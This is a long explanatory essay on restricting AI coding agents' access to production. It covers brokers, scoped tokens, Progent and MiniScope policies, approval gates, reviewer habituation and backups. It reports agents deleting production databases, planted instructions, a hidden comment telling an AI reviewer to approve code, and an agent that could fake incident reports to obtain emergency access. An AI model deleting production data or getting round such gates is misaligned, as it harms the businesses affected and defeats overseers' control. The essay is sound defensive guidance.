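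In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to run agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit which files, programs and networks an agent can use. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the NCSC wants organisations to set the sandbox's boundary by considering everything an agent could access or influence, including credentials. For particularly risky work, the NCSC prefers an environment with no outside connection, where the agent uses tools and information downloaded beforehand.

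Separation does not remove the connections that people have built between the separated systems. The rental company's pipeline and nightly sync job would still work, and a production credential on a developer's laptop would still give access to production. Separation also costs money and takes effort, which is why people skip it. Grigorev, for example, combined his two projects to save a few dollars a month.

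### Keeping credentials with a broker

A broker is a program that holds credentials and makes calls for the agent. When the agent sends a request, the broker checks it against its rules, adds the credential, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't leak it or use it elsewhere. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that such prevention should come before detection, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or hides its actions. Goel's test, in which removing secrets ended the leaks, supports this.

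A broker closes routes through credentials the agent can reach, but only for credentials that someone has moved into the broker. The team still has to remove old tokens from files and run the agent under an account that can't open the developer's other folders or saved logins. The broker also needs its own account or machine, because otherwise the agent could read its files.

A broker that forwards every request is another confused deputy, so it has to check which operation the agent requests and on which resource. Many agent frameworks don't do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they control which tools an agent may call but don't authorise each call unless developers add that check. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends that the services behind the tools also check the caller's role and scope on every call,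 because one integration that relies on the others' checks can undermine them all.

A broker can restrict an agent's access when a provider's tokens are too broad. Railway offered no token limited to changing domains, but a broker could have held PocketOS's account token and forwarded only domain requests.

### Short-lived tokens for one task

If an agent has to hold a credential itself, the credential can grant less access and expire sooner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives a GitHub example in which an older type of personal token can give a coding agent about 40 tools, including 16 that write, for every repository that the token's creator can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. GitHub can instead issue an application a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions.

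An expiry time limits how long a forgotten copy of a token can be used. If PocketOS's token had expired after an hour, the copy in the file would have been useless by the time the agent found it. But the deletion took nine seconds, so a short lifetime does little to stop an agent that finds a token while it is still valid. A narrow scope matters more because it also limits what the agent can do during that time.

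Microsoft suggests keeping an agent's identity stable and making only its extra access temporary, with an automatic return to the minimum when the work is done. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. In May, the NCSC similarly advised giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time and avoiding long-lived credentials where temporary ones will do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Checking each call doesn't replace these limits, because a system can authorise every call correctly and still leave an agent with access it has finished using, as *CreepScope* (2026) points out.

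Short-lived tokens leave two gaps. An agent that can request a new token whenever the old one expires effectively has permanent access, so the issuer needs grounds for refusing some requests. Expiry also doesn't undo anything the agent wrote while the token was valid.

### Ceilings that later grants can't exceed

Teams add permissions under pressure, often to fix something that has stopped working. A ceiling on permissions limits the damage when they grant too much. In AWS, a direct grant to a session can bypass a permissions boundary, so an explicit denial across the whole account is safer. The denial might cover deleting the live database or its backups, shortening retention periods, disabling encryption keys, and changing the ceiling itself. An administrator should control the denial from an account that the agent can't reach.

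Ceilings mainly block routes in which an agent changes access rights or the things recovery depends on. They don't stop harmful uses of the operations they allow, and they have no effect at other providers. A list of denied operations can also go out of date when a provider adds an operation or, as at Railway, keeps an old one that behaves differently. A list of allowed operations avoids this problem, but someone has to extend it whenever the work changes.

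*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to a single coding task. Its system, CapScope, sets a limit on the agent's authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so text that a stranger planted in the repository can't influence the limit. Any sub-agents that the agent hands work to can receive only authority within that limit.

### Restricting outgoing connections

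An agent can't use a credential if it can't contact the service that accepts it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default where possible, then permitting the necessary ones through allowlists or service-aware proxies. An allowlist names the destinations an agent may contact. A proxy is a program that all the agent's traffic passes through, and a service-aware proxy also examines what each request would make the service do.

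An address allowlist can't separate staging from production when both use the same address. If the rental company's agent has to manage staging servers at the hosting company, the allowlist must permit the hosting company's address, and a production token the agent happens to find will work there too. A service-aware proxy could permit requests about the staging project and refuse the rest.

Network limits can block an agent from services it doesn't need, which stops it from using any credentials it finds for them. This works even when nobody knows that the credentials exist, so the limits are a good backstop for an incomplete map. They leave open every route through a permitted service, such as the code repository or the staging database that feeds the sync job. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, so a team should include blocked destinations in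 its refusal tests.

### Read-only access in the database itself

The weaknesses in the two PostgreSQL tools show why a read-only setting in a tool isn't enough. A team can enforce the limit in the database by creating a login for the agent and granting it only the right to read the tables it needs. The database then refuses every write query, whether the model made a mistake, followed planted text or used a faulty tool. The team should also check rights the login gets indirectly, such as through a group or through functions that run with their owner's privileges.

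A read-only replica gives even stronger protection. It's a second server that receives changes from the live database and sends none back, so even a login with too many rights can't change the live records through it. A slow query on the replica also doesn't hold up customers.

This measure closes almost all routes through tools that do more than their names suggest, but only on one interface. The management interface and the files underlying the tables need separate limits.

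### Why written instructions don't enforce anything

Each measure so far involves a component that refuses a request. An instruction such as "never touch production" only adds text to the model's input, which the model may not follow. If the model generates a deletion request, the agent's software sends it and the service checks the credential, but neither compares the request with the instruction. Lemkin's eleven warnings and PocketOS's rule against guessing failed in this way. Microsoft lists relying on prompts instead of hard authorisation boundaries as a common mistake.

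Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, used a simple setting to test how well models follow an instruction to choose the least privilege. They gave each model a list of planned calls and a table showing which permissions allowed which calls. Commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the smallest sufficient set of permissions in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but even a model that chose correctly 99 times in 100 would need another safeguard for the remaining case.

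Instructions are still worth writing. Telling an agent which interface to use and when to stop and ask reduces both accidents and pointless refusals. But a team shouldn't treat an instruction as removing a route from the map.

### Working out what one task needs

The measures above apply the same limits to every task, although correcting a price and upgrading a server need different access. Several systems therefore set permissions for each task as it runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the levels at which systems can do this: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments a call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent gets. The systems' developers produced all the figures below, although some used benchmarks built by others.

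MiniScope combines a broker with a method for finding the smallest set of permissions. It starts from a service's OAuth scopes and the documentation that lists which API methods each scope allows. If scope B allows every method that scope A allows, MiniScope places A below B in a hierarchy. Scope names alone are unreliable, because in Google Calendar some scopes that sound narrower allow more methods than ones that sound broader.

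The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then chooses scopes:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if not, and each scope is weighted by the number of methods it allows. Suppose a task has to list events and edit one. Scope R allows 10 methods, including listing, and scope W allows 12, including both listing and editing. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately gives R and W, with a total weight of 22, while the solver picks W alone, with a weight of 12. Such overlap between scopes is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

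If a task needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user to either refuse them or allow them once, for the session or always. The agent gets a session token that only MiniScope accepts. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the user's real credential only if the call is allowed.

The number of methods a scope allows is a crude measure of danger, since a scope with one deletion method scores lower than one with ten read methods. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can use other measures instead. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that they don't discuss whether more than one set of scopes could have the lowest score. If two sets tie, one might permit deletion and the other not. MiniScope also can't distinguish between requests covered by the same scope. If one scope covers deleting both staging and production volumes,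 MiniScope will allow either request once the user has granted that scope.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The tests did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks agents completed with it. Zhu and colleagues also found that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included deleting emails, although the connector's interface offered only reading.

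### Letting permissions change during a task

An agent often can't tell which tools it needs until it has started a task. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tools required are unknown until the agent reads the list. But another email it reads may contain a planted instruction, so a system that grants the agent any tool that the emails seem to require will also help an attacker.

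Progent controls each tool call with a policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages to only one recipient. Ordinary code enforces the policy, applying the forbidding rules first and blocking any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, the model may propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A solver, like the ones behind AWS's analyser, checks whether

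A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy P′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a fixed rule. In the example, adding the tools for Alice's list is an expansion, but limiting Slack messages to the user's own account is not. If the planted email leads the model to propose forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver reports an expansion, which the approver can refuse. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

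The Progent paper reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded under different settings.

| Setting | What happens to a proposed expansion | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
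| No Progent | Not applicable | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only | The policy never changes | 2.5% |
| Accept all | It takes effect at once | 1.0% |
| Refuse all | It never takes effect | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Human review | A person decides, and also checks the initial policy | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, again with little change in the number of tasks completed. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

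Progent's headline figure of 1.0 per cent comes from the setting that accepts every policy expansion. The guarantee had no effect in that setting, so the figure reflects how well a language model wrote the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text may lead an update to relax them. The solver check prevents such relaxation only if someone refuses the expansion. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of updates were expansions, few enough for a person to review.

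Both benchmarks measure resistance to planted instructions, so they don't show how well Progent prevents accidents. A coding agent with a shell is also harder to control with Progent, because the whole command is a single argument, and it's hard to write a rule about its text that accounts for what a script will do. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it doesn't intercept calls to tools built into the agent, which in many coding agents include the shell.

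Progent limits which calls an agent may make, but not how long it holds the permission. Elastic least privilege, the 2026 proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, also puts a price on time. Each agent has a small permanent baseline. It can borrow further access within an envelope set by its owner, and a ceiling forbids certain combinations outright. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading private data and being able to send or change things outside, all in one session. Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills slowly, at a rate per minute of

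s × Σ h · w

The sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and h rises if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. With one of three elements present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third element regardless of the budget. The agent sees in advance how much of the budget each permission would use, so it could choose a way to do the job that uses less, or return access early.

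In the proposal's example, permission to read a public repository's code costs 1.5 units a minute, and permission to read and write it costs 12. An agent that reads for 14 minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions spends 93 units, while one that holds both for the full 20 minutes spends 240. These numbers come from a short simulation with invented settings. No one has yet tested how the proposal affects security or task completion with real agents, and Parkinson and colleagues say they don't know whether models will respond to the prices.

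A budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, which does little against a fast deletion. With the suggested settings, an agent could borrow an administrative permission for up to 6 minutes 40 seconds (60/9 minutes), over 40 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend that access whose misuse can't be undone go under the ceiling or need approval for each use. They also assume that every route passes through the component that issues credentials, but a forgotten token in a file provides a route that doesn't.

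### Eight months in a live network

Most of these designs have been tested only in benchmarks or simulations. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system in daily use, with more than 20 agents that help run a large cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres.

Each request from an agent includes the identities of the agent and the person it works for, and the context, such as the incident the agent is investigating. The agent can do only what all three allow. The system then checks five layers in turn: the platform, the tool, the function, the values in the request, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open. A refusal at any layer ends the request. The team responsible for each tool writes its rules in a file that colleagues review. After these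 files replaced a central list, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Faster changes also help security, because people who wait a week for a narrow permission are tempted to ask for a broad one.

Agents can't write to the core platform or to network devices. To make a repair, an agent requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested. The playbook makes the change with its own limited permissions.

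Over eight months, Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised writes. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all, and it wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. They also report that agents resolved over 1,400 tasks, but not how many the agents attempted, so the completion rate is unknown.

The zero is encouraging but hard to interpret. The design denies agents the most dangerous writes, so the zero is mainly evidence that the checks worked on requests that reached them. Malik and colleagues describe no separate search for changes that bypassed the checks. Their access table lets agents write to some office and development tools, subject to each tool's rules. If those tools include a repository that a pipeline deploys from, agents may still have an indirect route to production. Playbooks can also be a route, since an agent that chooses a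 playbook and its inputs has some of the playbook's authority.

One of their example rules refuses any value that begins with "prod-". This works only where production resources are named reliably, and you couldn't tell from the identifier of PocketOS's volume what the volume was for. Listing the staging resources that an agent may access is safer than trying to recognise production ones.

### Listing what an agent needs, or what it must never do

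Researchers disagree about how well fixed limits work. Parkinson and colleagues argue that no single set of permissions suits a general-purpose agent, because a set broad enough for all its tasks is broader than any one task requires. Zhu and colleagues say that rules written in advance rarely cover every case and often stop agents from doing useful work. Microsoft gives the example of a team that assigns an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it a broader role than intended.

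The opposing argument is that a company doesn't have to predict what an agent will need if it can name the effects it will never accept. Nobody can list in advance every file a coding agent will edit this year, but a company can easily write a rule against deleting the live database. Noyan's design includes such forbidden combinations, and even the elastic proposal depends on a fixed ceiling for its strongest guarantee.

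When someone sets limits for each task, the evidence for the first view is weaker than it seems. On AgentDojo, Progent's initial policy stopped most attacks and left task completion about the same, even without later updates. Shi and colleagues explain that many of the benchmark's tasks state their goals clearly, which real requests often don't. An older, coarser defence that removed whole tools before the task began reduced task completion more and let more attacks through, because it couldn't allow a tool for one purpose and forbid it for another. Malik and colleagues found a low rate of wrong refusals, but they studied agents with well-defined jobs and didn't count work that people never assigned because the agents lacked access.

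The accidents are a test of the second view. For each one, the table gives a judgement, based on the published accounts, of whether a short rule against the harmful effect would have prevented the damage without blocking the work.

| Case | Effect to forbid | Would the rule have blocked the task too? | What the rule would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting a production volume | No, the task concerned staging | A broker or proxy, since Railway's tokens had no limits by operation |
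| DataTalks.Club | Deleting the live database and its snapshots | No, the duplicates were separate resources | A denial at AWS, independent of the state file |
| Kiro at AWS | Deleting a live environment | Probably not | A narrower role for the engineer |
| Claude Opus 5 | Deleting tables in the live database | Perhaps, since the task was to repair the database's structure | A separate login for changes to the structure |
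| Replit | Deleting live records | Yes, because development used the same database | Separate databases first |
| Meta | Showing data to unauthorised staff | No, but the agent only posted advice | A limit on the employee who made the change, or on posting |

Short rules would probably have prevented the worst losses in the first three cases. At Replit, nobody could have written a useful rule until development and live data were separated, which is a reason to start with separation. At Meta, a list of effects forbidden to the agent's own identity would not have covered the route.

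The second view therefore holds for harm that software can recognise from the operation and the resource, such as deleting a database or disabling a key. These effects are also the hardest for a company to reverse. The first view is right about the rest of an agent's work, where permissions have to depend on the task and will sometimes be wrong. A company can use both, with a fixed limit on irreversible effects and narrower, changeable permissions within that limit.

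Governments are more cautious. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarises the advice as deploying agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks and strictly controlling their privileges. Under that advice, a company that can list neither what its agent needs nor what the agent must never do should not connect it to production yet.

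Neither kind of list deals with wrong values. The rental company's agent uses the same operation on the same table whether it sets a correct price or an incorrect one. The company can turn some mistakes into forbidden effects, for instance by having the database reject a price below zero or a change of more than 30 per cent. A price wrong by 5 per cent would still pass, and only a check of the change itself could catch it.

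## How should the changes that must reach production be made?

A company still has to fix bugs, correct records and upgrade servers, so it can't cut every route, but it can send these changes through a single gated one. An agent or an engineer proposes a change, and a separate system checks the proposal, gets any required approval and makes the change. Production rejects administrative changes from anywhere else. The live service still writes new bookings as customers make them, but changes to code, settings, servers and existing records go through the gate.

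The team then has one set of rules to examine and one log to read. It can also compare the access map with the write logs more easily, because any administrative write missing from the gate's log must have come by another route.

### Zero Touch Prod

Google built such a system before coding agents existed. Under its rule, described in *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), every change to production must be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made through audited emergency access. The rule was meant to prevent sabotage by insiders, as well as outages caused by mistyped commands, tests accidentally run on production, and errors in settings files.

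Google estimates that the rule could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. The estimate predates today's agents and concerns human error, so it doesn't show how many agent accidents the rule would stop. Agents do make some of the same mistakes as people, though. The Opus 5 agent that gave Prisma the address of the live database made much the same error as an engineer who runs a test on production.

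In a June 2024 description, Google divides access to its production services into administrative access, which covers commands that people send to running systems, and the software supply chain, which covers the code and settings those systems run. Google needs controls on both, because otherwise someone could put a harmful command that the administrative controls would block into a program, or use a command to make a change that code reviewers would reject.

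For the supply chain, Google checks that most production programs come from code that a second person has reviewed. For administrative access, engineers go through safe proxies, which are programs that run approved commands for them. One example, the Tool Proxy, handles a command to stop a production job as follows:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may use this tool.
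3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from a member of a second group.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output.

Except in emergencies, the servers refuse direct connections, so engineers have to go through the proxy. Harmless commands, such as checking how much memory a service uses, need no approval. The proxy can also limit the rate of risky operations, so a mistaken restart reaches only a few machines before someone notices.

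When a team knows in advance which operations it needs, Google prefers an even narrower design that replaces general commands with an interface offering only those operations. This suits agents well because a function that sets one vehicle's price is much easier to check than one that accepts any database query.

Safe proxies cost money to maintain, their rules can contain errors, and they are an attractive target for intruders. If a proxy fails, it can block all administrative work. Google runs several copies of each proxy in case one fails, and it gives teams templates with safe default rules.

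### One change from proposal to rollback

Suppose a supplier's file listed 212 electric cars at the rental company without tax, so their daily prices are too low. The coding agent has found the fault and proposes a correction. The agent has no production login, and the change goes through seven steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agent submits a file that specifies which cars to change, how to calculate the new prices, and why.
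2. **Preview.** A program with a read-only login lists every affected car with its old and new price. The list contains 1,530 cars, because the agent's search for "electric" also matched hybrids. The agent corrects the search, and the next preview lists 212.
3. **Automatic checks.** Ordinary code rejects the proposal if it deletes anything, affects more than 500 cars or changes any price by more than 30 per cent.
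4. **Approval.** The employee responsible for prices reads the list and approves it. The approval works once and expires after two hours.
5. **Execution.** A separate identity, which can update prices and nothing else, makes the change. It first compares the current prices with those in the preview, and if any differ, it changes nothing and asks for a new preview.
6. **Record.** The system stores the proposal, the preview, the approver's name and the result where the agent can't edit them.
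7. **Rollback.** The system keeps the old prices. If someone reverses the change, it restores only the cars that still have the price set in step 5, so it doesn't erase later corrections.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) proposes a similar division among a planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor. Each approval would work only once, and only for exactly what the gate examined.

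The agent shouldn't produce the preview itself. In this example, its summary would probably have repeated its mistaken belief that the search matched only electric cars. The approver also needs to see the effects of the change, not just the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command without its effects on the files. Even a short command can run a script, and approving it approves whatever the script contains.

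According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most informative prompts show the proposed edits or an overall plan, but most prompts in real products show just the raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. For the price correction, the prompt could state that a rollback takes a minute but won't recall quotes customers have already received.

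A preview can still miss effects outside the database. If a price change triggers an email to customers, a list of old and new prices won't show the email. Running the change on an isolated copy of the system may reveal it, if the copy includes the program that sends the email.

### What an approval covers

Suppose the price correction had been a script that reads the tax rate from a separate settings file. An employee approves the script, and someone then changes the rate from 20 to 2 per cent. The script is unchanged, but it now sets the wrong prices.

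Hossen's count of commits showed that the files an approved file depends on often change during ordinary development. A gate can detect such changes with a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes when the file does. The gate stores a digest when someone approves the change and recalculates it just before execution. If the digest covers only the script, the gate won't detect the new tax rate.

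For a single change, the simplest solution is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit, so that every file in the repository is the version that was approved. This doesn't work for standing approvals, such as permission for an agent to run a deployment command whenever it needs to, because the next commit would end the approval even if it only corrected a spelling mistake.

Hossen therefore proposes binding a standing approval to exactly the repository files that the run is configured to read. In the 20 repositories, such an approval would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten. The rate varied with the type of task. It was about 2 per cent of commits for certain policy decisions and nearly half for reusable workflow steps.

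The gate needs a reliable list of the files. Hossen's tests showed that coding agents don't produce one consistently, although they calculated the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records. A correct digest doesn't show whether the list is missing files, so Hossen recommends treating the agent's list only as a suggestion. The gate can check it against the deployment tool's own record of its inputs or a list that people have reviewed. It can also cover whole folders, though this causes some unnecessary renewals. With Terraform, a company can save a plan, have someone approve it, and then apply that saved plan.

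Hossen's method covers only files in the repository. A run also depends on downloaded packages, secrets and the current state of the cloud account, which need their own controls. In a database change, the records can change between approval and execution, so step 5 compares the current prices with the preview.

Standing approvals can also be too broad from the start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

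### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step doesn't protect anything if people click "yes" without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. A high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

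Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers might be more careful with their own production data. Even so, the decline suggests that each prompt becomes less useful as the number of prompts grows.

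Anthropic used the experiment to support a new default in which a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result, but its earlier tests also show the classifier's limits. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

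Something similar may happen with reviews of whole code changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public repositories. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by people fell in those repositories, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they couldn't measure code quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less.

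Approval fatigue is a strong reason not to ask people to approve every command, but a weaker reason not to ask them about a few important changes. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste and not safety, but the higher rate shows that people read the plans. A gate should therefore let automatic checks handle routine changes and send the rest to a person for approval, with a preview of each change.

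The team can check whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally submitting a harmful proposal that the executor will not run. If the approvers accept it, the team should assume that approval slows the route but can't be relied on to block harmful changes.

### How much the gate slows work down

Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think growing queues may explain this better than slower reading. An agent that proposes changes all day can submit them faster than people can review them.

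Suppose an agent proposes 60 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, more than one person can do in a day. If automatic checks can safely approve 50 of them, the other ten take an hour and 40 minutes. The company should decide which changes to approve automatically based on what could go wrong and whether it could reverse the damage. For example, a correction to the colour of one car could pass automatically, while a change to every price could wait for a person to review it.

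Delay is also a security problem, because people look for ways around a slow gate. An engineer who has waited all day may give the agent a personal login "just this once", which creates a new route. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes the same problem with an agent that carried on with a different approach after an interviewee had refused several requests, and it was unclear whether the agent still respected the limit. Refusing a request at the gate therefore protects production only if the other routes are closed.

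### When one AI agent reviews another

A company could save time by having a second agent approve the first one's changes. How much protection this adds depends on how often the two agents miss the same problems. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 per cent of harmful changes (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same ones, the second review catches nothing new and the figure stays at 20 per cent.

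*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family come close to the second case because they share design and training data. It adds that a reviewer with no external specification can check the code only against itself, and so can't determine whether the code does what someone wanted.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers. Each model judged 2,180 pieces of code, half correct and half wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code. All the wrong code came from agents that had submitted it as finished, so these mistakes may be harder to spot than most. A gate also has to catch mistakes like these, because the agent has already missed them.

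Having a different model review the work may help a little. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But this mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small and has a single author, and even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors.

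*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that coding agents can replace human inspection. It accepts that models may share blind spots and proposes requiring several independent agents, preferably based on different models, to agree. It also warns that a comment hidden in the code could instruct a reviewing agent to approve it. Requiring agreement would help with mistakes that agents make independently, but the same hidden comment might fool all of them.

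Checks against facts that the agent can't influence appear more useful. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents sequences of 20 coding requests, each building on the last, and judged the results with hidden tests. Without feedback, the agents completed 51 per cent of the sequences. They completed 59 per cent when they were told after each failure only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. An AI reviewer can still find problems before a person looks at a change, but its approval alone shouldn't be enough for a change that the company couldn't reverse.

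### Emergency access is also a route

The gate may be broken when production needs an urgent repair, so the company needs a way around it. At Google, staff can request temporary membership of a production role, usually for less than a day, if they give a reason and another person approves. For the most security-critical services, even emergency access needs that approval. Google makes one exception to avoid locking itself out of its systems. It keeps the keys for this exception offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs the whole session.

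Emergency access bypasses the normal checks, so it needs its own entry on the access map. The team should find out where the emergency credentials are, who can request access, and what counts as proof of an emergency. Google requires some requests to refer to an ongoing production emergency. If a company copied this rule but let its agent open incident reports, the agent could create the evidence it needs to get access. If an emergency password were in a shared document that the agent can read, the agent could skip the request process entirely.

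Google reviews emergency use afterwards and tries to remove the need for it, for example by adding the missing operation to a normal interface. Frequent emergencies may mean the gate is too slow or lacks an operation people need. The team should replace any password used in an emergency, in case a copy remains in a terminal log or a file on the agent's machine.

### Recovering from changes that get through

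Some harmful changes will pass every check, so the company also needs a way to reverse them. For deletions, a delay such as Railway's 48 hours is the cheapest protection. A company can build one into its own software by hiding a deleted record from users and erasing it 30 days later. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or erase records early, and a person should receive a list of what the system is about to erase. A delay doesn't protect records that an agent overwrites, unless the system keeps their old values.

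Backups protect against both kinds of damage, but production may still be able to overwrite them even if they are kept in a separate account. It is safer for the backup account to fetch the data through a read-only login and for production to have no access to that account. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a set date. The company can't undo the lock, so a mistaken setting may mean paying for unwanted copies until that date.

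The interval between backups determines how much data a deletion can destroy. Suppose the rental company takes 30 bookings an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes the database at a random moment. The newest backup is then at most one interval old, and half an interval old on average.

| Time between backups | Bookings lost on average | Bookings lost at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 360 | 720 |
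| 6 hours | 90 | 180 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | About 1 | 2 or 3 |

The table assumes that each backup finishes instantly. If a nightly backup starts at 2 a.m. and takes two hours, a deletion at 3.30 a.m. interrupts it. The newest complete copy is then 25.5 hours old, and the company loses 765 bookings.

Wrong values can cost more than a deletion, because people take longer to notice them. If the company restores the whole database, it also loses every booking made since the last correct copy. With r bookings an hour, T hours between backups and D hours before anyone notices, the worst loss is

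r × (T + D)

With daily backups and an error that goes unnoticed for three days, the worst loss is 30 × (24 + 72) = 2,880 bookings. Even hourly backups would reduce this only to 2,190. The company does better to restore the backup beside the live database and copy back only the damaged values. This is another reason the gate keeps the old prices from each change.

A restore drill tests whether these measures work. Someone who didn't set up the backups restores one into an empty account, using only credentials and instructions that would survive the loss of production. They time the work, count the missing bookings and check that the application runs on the restored data. Grigorev's nightly restore test automates part of this. The team should also practise repairing a single table, since it will probably need to do that more often than rebuild the whole database.

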